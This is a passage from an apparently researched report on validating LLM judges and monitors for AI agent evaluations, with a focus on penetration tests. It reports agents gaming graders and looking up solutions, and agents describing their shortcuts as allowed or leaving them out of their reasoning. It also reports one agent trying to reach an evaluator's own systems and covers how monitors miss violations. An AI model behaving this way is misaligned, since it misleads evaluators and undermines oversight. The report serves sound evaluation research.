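| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Average of the four step scores | | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| Share of subgoals with the correct final status (%) | | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Task score (100 minus the average error in the percentage of subgoals completed) | | 96.0 | 93.0 |

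The judge came close to human performance at the subgoal and task levels. But scores at these levels depend only on whether the agent completed each subgoal, so they leave out feasibility and progress, where the judge did worst. Mistakes can also cancel out. A judge that picks the wrong step as the one that completed a subgoal can still be right that the subgoal was completed, and one that wrongly passes one subgoal and wrongly fails another can still get the task score right.

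The judge's score for progress may even be too high. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang et al.) counted a progress verdict only if the judge had correctly decided whether the subgoal was feasible. This rule probably excluded some of the hardest steps.

Since all four step scores come from the same trajectories, length alone can't explain why the judge scored 97.0 on one question and 61.9 on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the questions about feasibility and progress are more subjective. For example, if an agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist or may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. The human annotators also agreed less on these questions, but their agreement was still high, so subjectivity probably accounts for only part of the gap.

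More reasoning raised the judge's score for progress from 69.5 with no reasoning to 74.7 at the highest setting, but lowered its score for feasibility from 67.5 to 61.9. Annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at the highest setting. The extra reasoning seems to have made the judge more likely to rate infeasible subgoals as feasible. In a penetration test, such a judge might fail an agent for giving up too early even though no usable technique remained.

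*iOSWorld* also gives reason to doubt that length is the main problem, at least on shorter records. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on 88% of runs that used one app, 91% of runs that used several, and 86% of runs in which the agent had to work out a user's habits from data on the phone. The runs with one app averaged about 16 steps and the others nearly 40, so agreement didn't fall steadily as runs got longer. The type of criterion mattered more. The judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections but was wrong on 15.1% of the 166 about what the agent reported or answered.

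Length probably matters once a record runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but a difficult criterion is still difficult to judge in a short record. An evaluator could separate the two effects by hiding the same forbidden login among 20 harmless calls in one record and 200 in another, then asking the judge the same question about both. The same test would work for prohibited shortcuts, which judges can also miss in long transcripts.

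### A balanced judge can still miss violations

In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with people on 148 of 1,094 criteria. It wrongly passed 79, about 22% of those people had marked as unmet, and wrongly failed 69, about 9% of those they had marked as met. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge had no strong bias in either direction, but people had marked about 67% of the criteria as met, so it had about half as many chances to be too lenient as too strict.

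A judge that makes about as many lenient errors as strict ones may be good enough for ranking phone agents, because the errors largely cancel out in an agent's average score. The 22% matters much more to a client who wants to know whether an agent broke a rule. If a judge missed the same share of scope violations, more than one in five would go unreported, even if its errors balanced overall.

Jang and colleagues also tried splitting the record, which could in principle help with long trajectories. One version of the judge examined each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step appeared to meet it. This judge wrongly passed 188 criteria instead of 79, and its agreement with people on criteria (kappa) fell from 0.69 to 0.51. Under this rule, the chance of a false pass grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of making an unmet criterion look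 met, a run of 34 steps has a 29% chance of a false pass.

For a prohibition, the same design would tend to make the judge too strict. If one apparent violation fails the whole run, a 1% false alarm rate on each of 138 calls would cause 75% of compliant runs to fail. It would be safer to use the individual checks to flag suspicious calls, then have a judge or a person examine those calls together.

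### From computer tasks to security

*OSWorld-Pro* and *iOSWorld* are useful for their detailed human labels, but they don't contain penetration tests. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) also covers ordinary phone use. It tests five judge models and six judging methods on 931 trajectories. The best combination of model and method judged 90.9% of the trajectories correctly, and no method was consistently best. According to the study, misclassifying even 10% to 15% of trajectories can substantially change the ranking of agents.

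These results are most relevant to outcome criteria. Deciding whether an agent sent an email resembles deciding whether it gained administrator rights, because in both cases the judge can usually point to one piece of evidence. Judges probably also struggle to assess feasibility in security tasks, and may do worse there, because even an expert often can't tell whether a network has another way in.

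Conduct criteria are less comparable. The computer tasks mostly require agents to take actions, while many rules of engagement prohibit actions. A judge also needs little specialist knowledge to recognise a sent email, but much more to recognise that a command put a server at risk. A screenshot shows the state of the screen whether or not an action worked, whereas a command may print only its successes, as in call 57 of the running example. A judge with high agreement on office or phone tasks is therefore worth trying on security work, but it still needs to be tested there.

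### Preferences for longer runs and familiar models

Judges may also respond to features of a trajectory that are irrelevant to the criterion. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) names three possible biases in judges that compare trajectories. Trajectory-length bias is a preference for the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing. The other two are failures to notice errors: a call to a tool that doesn't exist (hallucination blindness) and a wrong value given to a real tool (argument blindness).

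KC tests for such biases by damaging a correct trajectory and asking a judge to choose between the original and the damaged copy. The nine kinds of damage include inserting a made-up tool call, changing a value and adding repeated steps at the end. The original should always win, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. An evaluator could use a similar test for security by changing the address in a scan command from 10.0.4.71 to 10.0.4.17, which looks almost the same but belongs to a different machine, PAYROLL01.

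KC describes these tests but reports no results on trajectories. In the published measurements, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared pairs of ordinary texts. It chose a worse text padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). These results suggest that padding can sway a small judge but don't show how often it would sway a large one reading a penetration test.

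Some evidence comes from agent trajectories on other tasks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes judges that seem to treat more tool use as more helpful, so an agent could raise its score by making irrelevant calls. *AgentProcessBench* reports that judges often miss small factual errors or policy violations in long texts, and overlook agents that repeat a failed action without changing strategy. Both weaknesses would affect the criterion about trying several techniques, because a judge might see an agent as persistent when it had run the same failed attack 20 times with tiny changes.

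KC suggests correcting for length in the judge's prompt. If a judge's choice often changes when the two options swap places, KC recommends presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *BabelJudge* reports no tests of either remedy, and reversing the order is useless when a judge grades one trajectory against a rule, as in a compliance check. Text within a trajectory can also influence the judge that reads it.

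Evaluators also worry that a judge will favour models from its own family. In *SecRespond*, Wang and colleagues compared each of their three judges' scores with the average of all three, using reports by one model from each family. They found little sign of favouritism. The judges differed mainly in strictness, and GPT-5.4 Pro generally gave agents the lowest scores. This method understates any favouritism because each judge's scores are part of the average. If one judge gave its own family 3 extra points, the average would rise by 1, and the judge would appear only 2 points too generous. The method also can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

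Studies that used only one judge give weaker evidence about whether judges favour their own model family. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated four Claude models above itself. It judged that it had completed 74.8% of tasks and that the Claude models had completed 75.7% to 77.7%. But when it assessed the share of feasible subgoals completed, it put all three GPT-5.6 models, at about 93%, ahead of every Claude model, at 86% to 91%. Either ranking could be accurate, and without human labels for the same runs, neither can show whether the judge favoured its own family.

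In *iOSWorld*, Jang and colleagues had people grade only 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 32 by GPT-5.4 Mini, which also served as the judge. GPT-5.4 Mini passed two fewer runs than people did in each group, so it was no more lenient with its own runs than with Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 also showed no sign of favouring itself when it judged its own 128 runs. It passed 30.5% of them, a lower share than four of the other five judges did.

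## Telling a real solution from a prohibited shortcut

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access controls. It then looked up a published solution, adapted the technique and solved the challenge. The programmatic grader passed the run, as it would have if the agent had worked out the attack itself. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) uses this run to show how shortcuts inflate scores. A reader of the trajectory can see what happened, but only from a few of the messages.

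Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, divide such shortcuts into two kinds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough or a flag left in a configuration file by mistake. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. For example, some agents had to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but they overloaded the server instead. This satisfied the check because it only tested whether the server had stopped responding.

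The same action can be a shortcut in one test and good work in another. Suppose the agent in the running example finds last year's penetration-test report on a file server and uses a password from it that still works. The client would want to know, because a criminal could do the same. But if a laboratory had copied the network to measure how well agents find weaknesses and forgotten to delete the report, the agent's success would be solution contamination. The trajectory could be identical in both tests, so a judge needs to know what the test is for.

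Evaluators also define shortcuts differently. CAISI's *Background* to its review counts solutions that defeat the evaluator's intent, even if no stated rule forbids them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts actions outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. CAISI's definition makes sense for comparing agents' skill, because a looked-up answer reveals little about skill whether or not a rule forbade it. A client who wants to know whether an agent obeys its instructions should count only broken rules.

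### Three reviewers and the intended solution

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the centre searched for cheating in transcripts too numerous to read by hand. Three models review each transcript, using the original grade, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer lists any shortcuts it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the relevant message numbers. CAISI's published figures include detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which a shortcut had succeeded.

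Averaging, like a majority vote, can discard a shortcut that only one reviewer noticed. If one reviewer gives a confidence of 10 and the other two find nothing, the average is 3.3, assuming finding nothing counts as 0. CAISI doesn't specify how it scores reviewers who find nothing.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions to capture-the-flag challenges as cheating, since organisers hide flags in many ways. The official write-ups, which explain the intended solution, were especially useful and made the reviewers much more reliable. The reviewers also struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them. In a client's network, there is usually no intended solution to give reviewers.

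Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. One of CAISI's old rules banned looking up additional details about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. The new rule allows downloading the source code but bans looking up detailed analyses and ready-made attacks. CAISI doesn't report how much this or any of its other changes helped.

CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and narrowed the rubric after people had read the flagged runs. This order is sensible because people can recognise a false alarm when they read it, but they never see a shortcut that the reviewers missed. Disagreements between the reviewers also helped CAISI find unclear rules.

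Agreement between judge models can't replace human review. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and its two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs. But in a small human review that focused on difficult cases, the human label contradicted the judges on 5 of the 23 cases where they agreed with each other. The judges' error rate on ordinary runs is probably lower.

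### A monitor checked against known cases

AISI used a single LLM monitor to look for shortcuts in its hacking challenges. The monitor labels whole trajectories and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many shortcuts it missed by running it on ones that people had already found.

Every model attempted shortcuts, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to figures from AISI's charts given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each of the five models had 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted shortcuts.

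AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. They are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more shortcuts than it wrongly reports. For example, if it caught 80% of shortcuts and 72% of its flags were correct (the share an expert confirmed in the *ScopeBench* sample), a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 9%. AISI's post gives neither figure for its monitor. The monitor may also miss more shortcuts than AISI's test suggests, because people had already found the ones in that test.

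AISI also has people review transcripts for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no shortcut has gone uncaught in those results.

Asking agents about their behaviour was not a reliable way to identify shortcuts. AISI found that they described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, and often called them allowed. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the shortcut in 87% of cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40%. A judge should therefore base its verdict on the agent's tool calls and their results, and shouldn't accept the agent's explanation without checking it.

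Failed runs also need review, because a flag check would record only that the agent had failed. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert.

### Combining a judge with a pattern check

Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Each model attempted each challenge under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention shortcuts, one told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and the strictest listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. This produced 1,518 trajectories, which went through four stages of review:

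1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full transcript and decides whether the agent attempted a shortcut.
2. A program searches the transcript for patterns associated with known shortcuts. It flags anything suspicious, even if the action may be legitimate.
3. If the program flags something that the judge didn't, the judge looks at that action again in context.
4. A person resolves the remaining disagreements and checks a sample of the judge's less confident verdicts.

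The program and the judge have different weaknesses. The program searches message 200 as thoroughly as message 2, but it takes little account of context. In many challenges, the agent is supposed to make the target server reveal a file containing the flag. Reading a copy of that file in the agent's own workspace is a shortcut, even though the command may look the same. The judge can tell the two apart by working out where the command ran.

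Kouremetis and colleagues added the program after reading several hundred transcripts and noticing that the judge missed more shortcuts in those with over 100 messages. Transcripts of that length were common, since the study's average was about 111 messages. A judge that does well on shorter transcripts may not be reliable on these. For instance, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tests how well models detect shortcuts in 517 trajectories, but the longest has only 49 messages.

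Kouremetis and colleagues didn't test their judge independently before the study. They relied on results from Caldwell and colleagues' *ScopeJudge*, which tested whether judges could identify individual out-of-scope tool calls. That task is related but different, and the best judge had an F1 of only 0.66. The later stages probably corrected many errors, but Kouremetis and colleagues don't report how many verdicts each stage changed.

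The judge and the program could still both miss an unfamiliar kind of shortcut late in a long transcript, and the run would then normally count as clean. The judge can also dismiss a correct flag from the program on its second look, and a person may never see the disagreement. To estimate how many shortcuts the process misses, people would have to read a sample of the runs it cleared.

The strictest instructions changed which shortcuts agents attempted. Runs with web shortcuts, such as looking up solutions, fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which agents looked for answers in their own workspace or the evaluation's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. A judge that is good at recognising looked-up solutions may therefore do worse once the rules forbid them, because a larger share of the remaining shortcuts don't use the web.

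### Evidence from outside the transcript

A transcript may not show everything that affected a score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector that read only transcripts with a system that also used records from the evaluation infrastructure, such as what the grader received and where the score came from. The aim was to distinguish runs in which an agent used a shortcut from runs in which one was available but not used. The system with the extra records was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for the transcript-only detector.

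These tasks weren't penetration tests, and the comparison probably favours the system with more records, because a transcript may not show which shortcuts a task left open. But the gap is large enough to strengthen the case for letting the judge read saved logs.

Such records still need interpretation. In one task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One run did this from the supplied data, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and copied them. Both received full marks. The copied answers were in the correct format and reached the grader through the permitted channel, so a reviewer could recognise the shortcut only by understanding what the agent had downloaded.

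### Why estimates for the same benchmark differ so much

Hamin and Edelman report that agents solved a Cybench challenge through a shortcut in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs. When the instructions didn't mention shortcuts, Kouremetis and colleagues found them in 37.1% of successful runs. They also cite an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

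Part of the difference comes from using different denominators. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, 506 runs had no instructions about shortcuts. Of these, 210 succeeded, and 78 of the successful runs involved a shortcut. That is 37.1% of the successful runs but 15.4% of all runs.

| Audit | Runs counted | Share of successful runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solved through a shortcut | Not reported | 0.3% |
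| Stein and colleagues | Solved through a shortcut | 3.4% | Not reported |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instructions about shortcuts | Passed, with a shortcut attempted | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest instructions | Passed, with a shortcut attempted | 5.9% | 2.2% |

Instructions also make a large difference, as the last two rows show. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier audits may have found fewer shortcuts because the audited evaluations already discouraged them. This explanation probably doesn't apply to CAISI's figure, because CAISI acknowledges that its Cybench instructions didn't tell agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs.

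The definitions differ too. Kouremetis and colleagues count a search for a published solution even if it finds nothing useful, so some of their 78 runs may have succeeded without help from the shortcut. CAISI's 0.3% includes only runs in which the shortcut produced the solution.

On three of the hardest challenges, agents given no instructions about shortcuts passed 20 runs, all of which involved a shortcut. When the instructions discouraged shortcuts, agents passed these challenges cleanly only once in 129 valid runs, so shortcuts probably produced nearly all of the 20 passes. Those 20 alone make up 4% of the 506 runs, more than ten times CAISI's rate, so the stricter definition can't account for the whole gap.

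CAISI's definition is broader in one respect, because it counts guessing a flag as an attempted shortcut, while Kouremetis and colleagues don't count guesses. CAISI found that every model it examined for guessing had tried it at least once, always without success.

The agents and challenges also differed. CAISI reviewed mostly older models and, on Cybench, found successful shortcuts only by o3 and GPT-5. Its agents reached the internet through general-purpose tools, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs dedicated web search and reading tools. They also used only medium-difficulty challenges, and the three hard ones above account for about a third of all the attempts they found. Fewer agents would probably have tried shortcuts on easier challenges.

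Finally, the audits may have missed different numbers of shortcuts. CAISI required an average confidence of 5 from its reviewers, while Kouremetis and colleagues added a program designed to catch anything suspicious. Neither team reports trying the other's method on its own transcripts. Running both methods on the same transcripts would show how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in detection.

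### How to score a run that contains a shortcut

After a reviewer finds a shortcut, the evaluator must decide how to score the run. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting a solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of a shortcut. Without instructions about shortcuts, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%. The researchers attribute the whole gap to cheating and describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes showed no sign of a shortcut.

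The solve rate is a good measure of how often agents succeed without a shortcut, but it can understate their ability, because an agent that looks up an answer might have found it unaided. When instructed to solve the challenges legitimately, GPT-5.4 passed 11, 9 of them cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20.

Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of up to four challenges may be due to chance, but these differences are larger. Across the 21 models with valid runs under both conditions, total passes went from 205 to 204, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. The reviewers may have missed some shortcuts after the instructions changed, but many agents had probably taken shortcuts on challenges they could have solved without them.

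An evaluator who wants to measure skill should forbid shortcuts, block them where possible, and repeat the runs that contain them. A firm checking compliance shouldn't replace those runs, because the agent broke the rule whether or not it could have solved the task without the shortcut.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

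| How METR scored runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, it relied on additional benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The first two calculations also depend on detecting the cheating, because a successful run with an undetected shortcut counts as a success in both.

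## How to test a judge before relying on it

A judge's results don't show which violations it missed. To estimate how many it missed, an evaluator has to test the judge on cases that experts have already labelled. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives detailed advice on how to do this. Its team, which includes researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR, acknowledges that much of what evaluators know about the subject comes from informal experiments, so most of the recommendations are professional advice that nobody has tested systematically.

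### Write the criteria and collect the cases

The evaluator starts with the criteria. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining each category in detail, with examples of what does and doesn't match it. They also recommend putting everything that affects a verdict in the rubric and only the procedure in the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge may follow rules that the experts never saw. For PAYROLL01, the rubric could say that scanning a range of addresses that includes the server is a violation, while asking for a list of machines is allowed.

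The evaluator then draws a calibration set, the sample that experts will label, and splits it in two. The evaluator uses one part to improve the judge and saves the other for testing the final version. All verdicts from one trajectory should go into the same part, so that the final test contains only trajectories that weren't used to improve the judge.

A purely random sample may contain very few violations, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling from every category of verdict, including uncertain cases. They also stress the need to read runs in which the judge found no violations.

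Samples drawn this way need weighting. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 83 of 1,000 cases and 45 of the flags were real. Suppose experts read all 83 flagged cases and a random 100 of the other 917, and find one violation among the 100. The judge seems to have caught 45 of 46 violations, or 98%. But the 100 cases represent 917, so the one miss represents about nine, and the judge's recall is closer to 83%. If the experts had found no violations in the 100, there could still be as many as 25 in the 917 (at 95% confidence), and recall could be as low as 64%.

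### Have several experts label them blind

The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. Dubois and colleagues add that researchers who label cases for their own judge should put them in random order. One careful person may be enough to label objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but subjective criteria need several people, and most conduct criteria require enough interpretation to count as subjective.

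A worked example in the guide shows how easily a test can fall short of this. The researchers wanted to know whether agents were failing hacking challenges because they refused to attempt them. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, so they gave the transcripts to an LLM judge. On 400 labelled samples, it had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. (The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at this point, so it is unclear which was the judge.)

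These scores suggest that a judge can recognise a clear-cut behaviour in security transcripts almost perfectly. But the researchers labelled the samples themselves because they considered refusal fairly objective. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and reran the judge on the same samples. The change was sensible, but rerunning the judge on the cases that prompted it can't show how well the new definition works elsewhere. Some of the old labels may also be wrong under the new definition. After a change like this, the evaluator needs to test the judge on fresh cases.

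### Fix the judge, then test it once

Before the final test, the evaluator freezes everything that could change a verdict, including the model version, the prompt, the judge's tools and the rule for combining several judges' verdicts. If the judge reports its confidence, the evaluator also has to set in advance the confidence level at which a suspected problem gets flagged.

Suppose that on the development cases, a threshold of 7 out of 10 catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean cases, while a threshold of 4 catches 90% and wrongly flags 4%. In 1,000 cases with 50 violations, the lower threshold catches five more violations and produces 19 more false alarms. A client with a payroll server to protect would probably accept that. The evaluator has to choose the threshold before the final test, because if they try ten thresholds on the test cases and report the best result, that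 result will be partly due to luck.

The evaluator then runs the judge on the unseen cases and reports the misses and false alarms for each criterion. If the results are poor, the evaluator can improve the judge, but the test cases then become development cases and the next test needs new ones.

### How many violations the test needs

If a judge catches all 30 violations in a test, the result rules out only miss rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A judge with a 9.5% miss rate would still catch all 30 about one time in 20, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. After *n* violations with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

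| Violations in the test | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95%) | Random cases needed if 5% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% | 9,460 |

Showing that a judge misses fewer than 1% of violations requires testing it on about 300 violations with no misses. If it misses one, the test needs more than 470. The figures in *PentestJudge* imply that expert review costs $94 per run, so having one expert read 6,000 runs would cost more than half a million dollars.

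Dubois and colleagues followed earlier work in labeling 25% of their dataset, and they list the right sample size as an open question. A percentage is a poor guide because 25% may include far more violations than the evaluator needs if the dataset is large, or none if it is small.

Adding violations deliberately is easier than waiting for them to occur. An evaluator can edit clean records or instruct an agent to break a rule. The evaluator can also use a broad search to find suspicious runs for experts to read. The added violations should be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the agent attacks PAYROLL01 by name in every added case, the measured miss rate will be lower than the judge's miss rate on real violations.

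Added violations also inflate precision. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring recall on the violations and the false-alarm rate on a random sample of clean runs, and then calculating precision for the share of violations expected in actual use:

precision = recall × share / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))

The judge in the earlier example had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. If 1% of cases were violations, its precision would be only 0.19, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

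### Verdicts from one run are not independent

These sample sizes are valid only if each case is a separate test of the judge, and twenty verdicts on one trajectory are not separate tests. If the judge doesn't link 10.0.4.17 to PAYROLL01, it may get several scope criteria wrong for the same reason. Likewise, if an agent connects to the server 30 times under the same alias, a judge that recognises the alias will probably catch all 30 connections, but it has passed only one test.

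A standard formula estimates how many independent cases the verdicts are worth:

effective number = number of verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of verdicts per trajectory and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same trajectory. If an evaluator has 300 verdicts, 20 from each of 15 trajectories, and *r* is 0.2, those verdicts are worth about 63 independent ones. Labelling one or two criteria in each of many trajectories gives more information per verdict than labelling every criterion in a few, but experts then spend more of their time reading. Runs by the same agent on the same network can also share errors, so a test should cover several agents and networks if the evaluator wants to rely on the judge for more than one agent or network.

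### Modelling how the judge differs from experts

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, present a statistical framework that can account for such groupings. In their models, a score depends on both who gave it and what they were grading. A version for yes-or-no verdicts in the running example could be:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × judge + β₂ × agent + β₃ × judge × agent + *u*

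Here *p* is the probability that a grader passes a run. "Judge" is 1 for the LLM judge and 0 for an expert, and "agent" is 1 for one of two agents and 0 for the other. A positive β₁ means the judge is more lenient than the experts towards the agent coded 0. If β₃ isn't zero, the judge's leniency differs between the two agents, as it would if the judge favoured its own model family. The term *u* adjusts for runs that all graders tend to pass or fail. The evaluator can add another term that lets the judge's leniency vary between runs, which accounts for errors that cluster in a few of them.

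The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Before looking at the results, the evaluator can set limits within which a difference is too small to matter. If the whole range for β₁ falls within those limits, the judge and the experts are equivalent for practical purposes. *Skewed Score* mentions a common choice of about ±0.18 on this scale, which would move a pass rate from 50% to 54.5%. A client may want tighter limits for a critical rule.

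A judge can match the experts on average but disagree with them on individual runs, since lenient and strict errors can cancel out. The framework can detect this by checking whether graders differ more on some items than on others. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but don't measure how accurate real judges are.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

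Once an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, simple arithmetic can correct the pass rate it reports. Suppose the judge passes 60% of runs. In the test, it passed 90% of the runs that deserved to pass (its sensitivity) and failed 80% of those that deserved to fail (its specificity). The passes it reports are a mixture of correct and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

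Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.57.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the evaluator measured each on 50 runs and applied the judge to 1,000 new ones, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.47 to 0.68. If the evaluator ignored the judge's errors, the interval would be much too narrow, running from 0.57 to 0.63.

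The formula is also accurate only if the judge's error rates on the new runs match those in the test. Suppose a new agent breaks rules in subtler ways, and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 without anyone noticing. The judge still passes 60% of runs, and the evaluator still calculates 0.57, but the true rate is now 0.40.

If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the judge passes good and bad runs at about the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero and the formula is useless. The formula can also give impossible answers. With the original error rates, an observed pass rate of 15% would give a true rate of −7%, which means the error rates don't fit the new runs or the sample is too small.

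The correction is especially sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate when violations are rare. Suppose a judge flags 8.3% of runs and catches 90% of violations. If its false-alarm rate is 4%, the formula gives a true violation rate of 5%. If the false-alarm rate is 6%, it gives 2.7%. An evaluator would need a large sample of clean runs to tell these two false-alarm rates apart.

Even when the formula works, it corrects only the overall pass rate. In 1,000 runs with the original numbers, the judge passes 600, of which about 86 should have failed. The formula estimates the number of false passes but can't identify them, so a client can't use it to find out whether a particular agent left PAYROLL01 alone.

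### When a judge may replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to take an expert's place. Error rates don't settle this, since experts make mistakes too. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each case, it checks whether the judge or the excluded expert agrees with more of the remaining experts. It then calculates the share of cases in which the judge does at least as well as the expert, and the share in which the expert does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the humans are experts. The judge passes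 if it wins against at least half of the experts after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The results varied a lot between questions about the same material. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The researchers advise testing each domain separately. In a penetration test, it would also make sense to test each critical criterion separately, since a judge that can replace an expert on administrator rights may not be able to replace one on service disruption.

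The basic version of the test is unsuitable when violations are rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 cases, five of which are violations, and a judge never flags anything. The judge ties with each expert on 95 cases and loses on five. The gap of 0.05 is significantly below the margin of 0.2, so under the test's rule this useless judge beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. An evaluator could also use a set where about half the cases are violations, which the same judge would fail.

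*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) presents a newer test that would reject the judge in this example. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. Because the experts in this example never disagreed, the test would allow no drop in alpha. Replacing one of the three experts with the judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

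The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every case. That suits security work, where one expert may have time for only a few long trajectories. Each case still needs at least three labels. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which involved penetration testing. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so success on other work is weak evidence that a judge can replace a penetration tester.

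About 100 cases were often enough for a judge to pass the replacement test, far fewer than the 6,000 needed to show a miss rate below 1%. The test needs fewer because it checks only whether the judge is about as good as a typical expert. If 100 cases include five violations and the judge catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Experts and judges may also miss the same things, such as an alias that none of them recognises. Omar and colleagues note that this limits every test that relies on human labels.

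### Sending split verdicts to people

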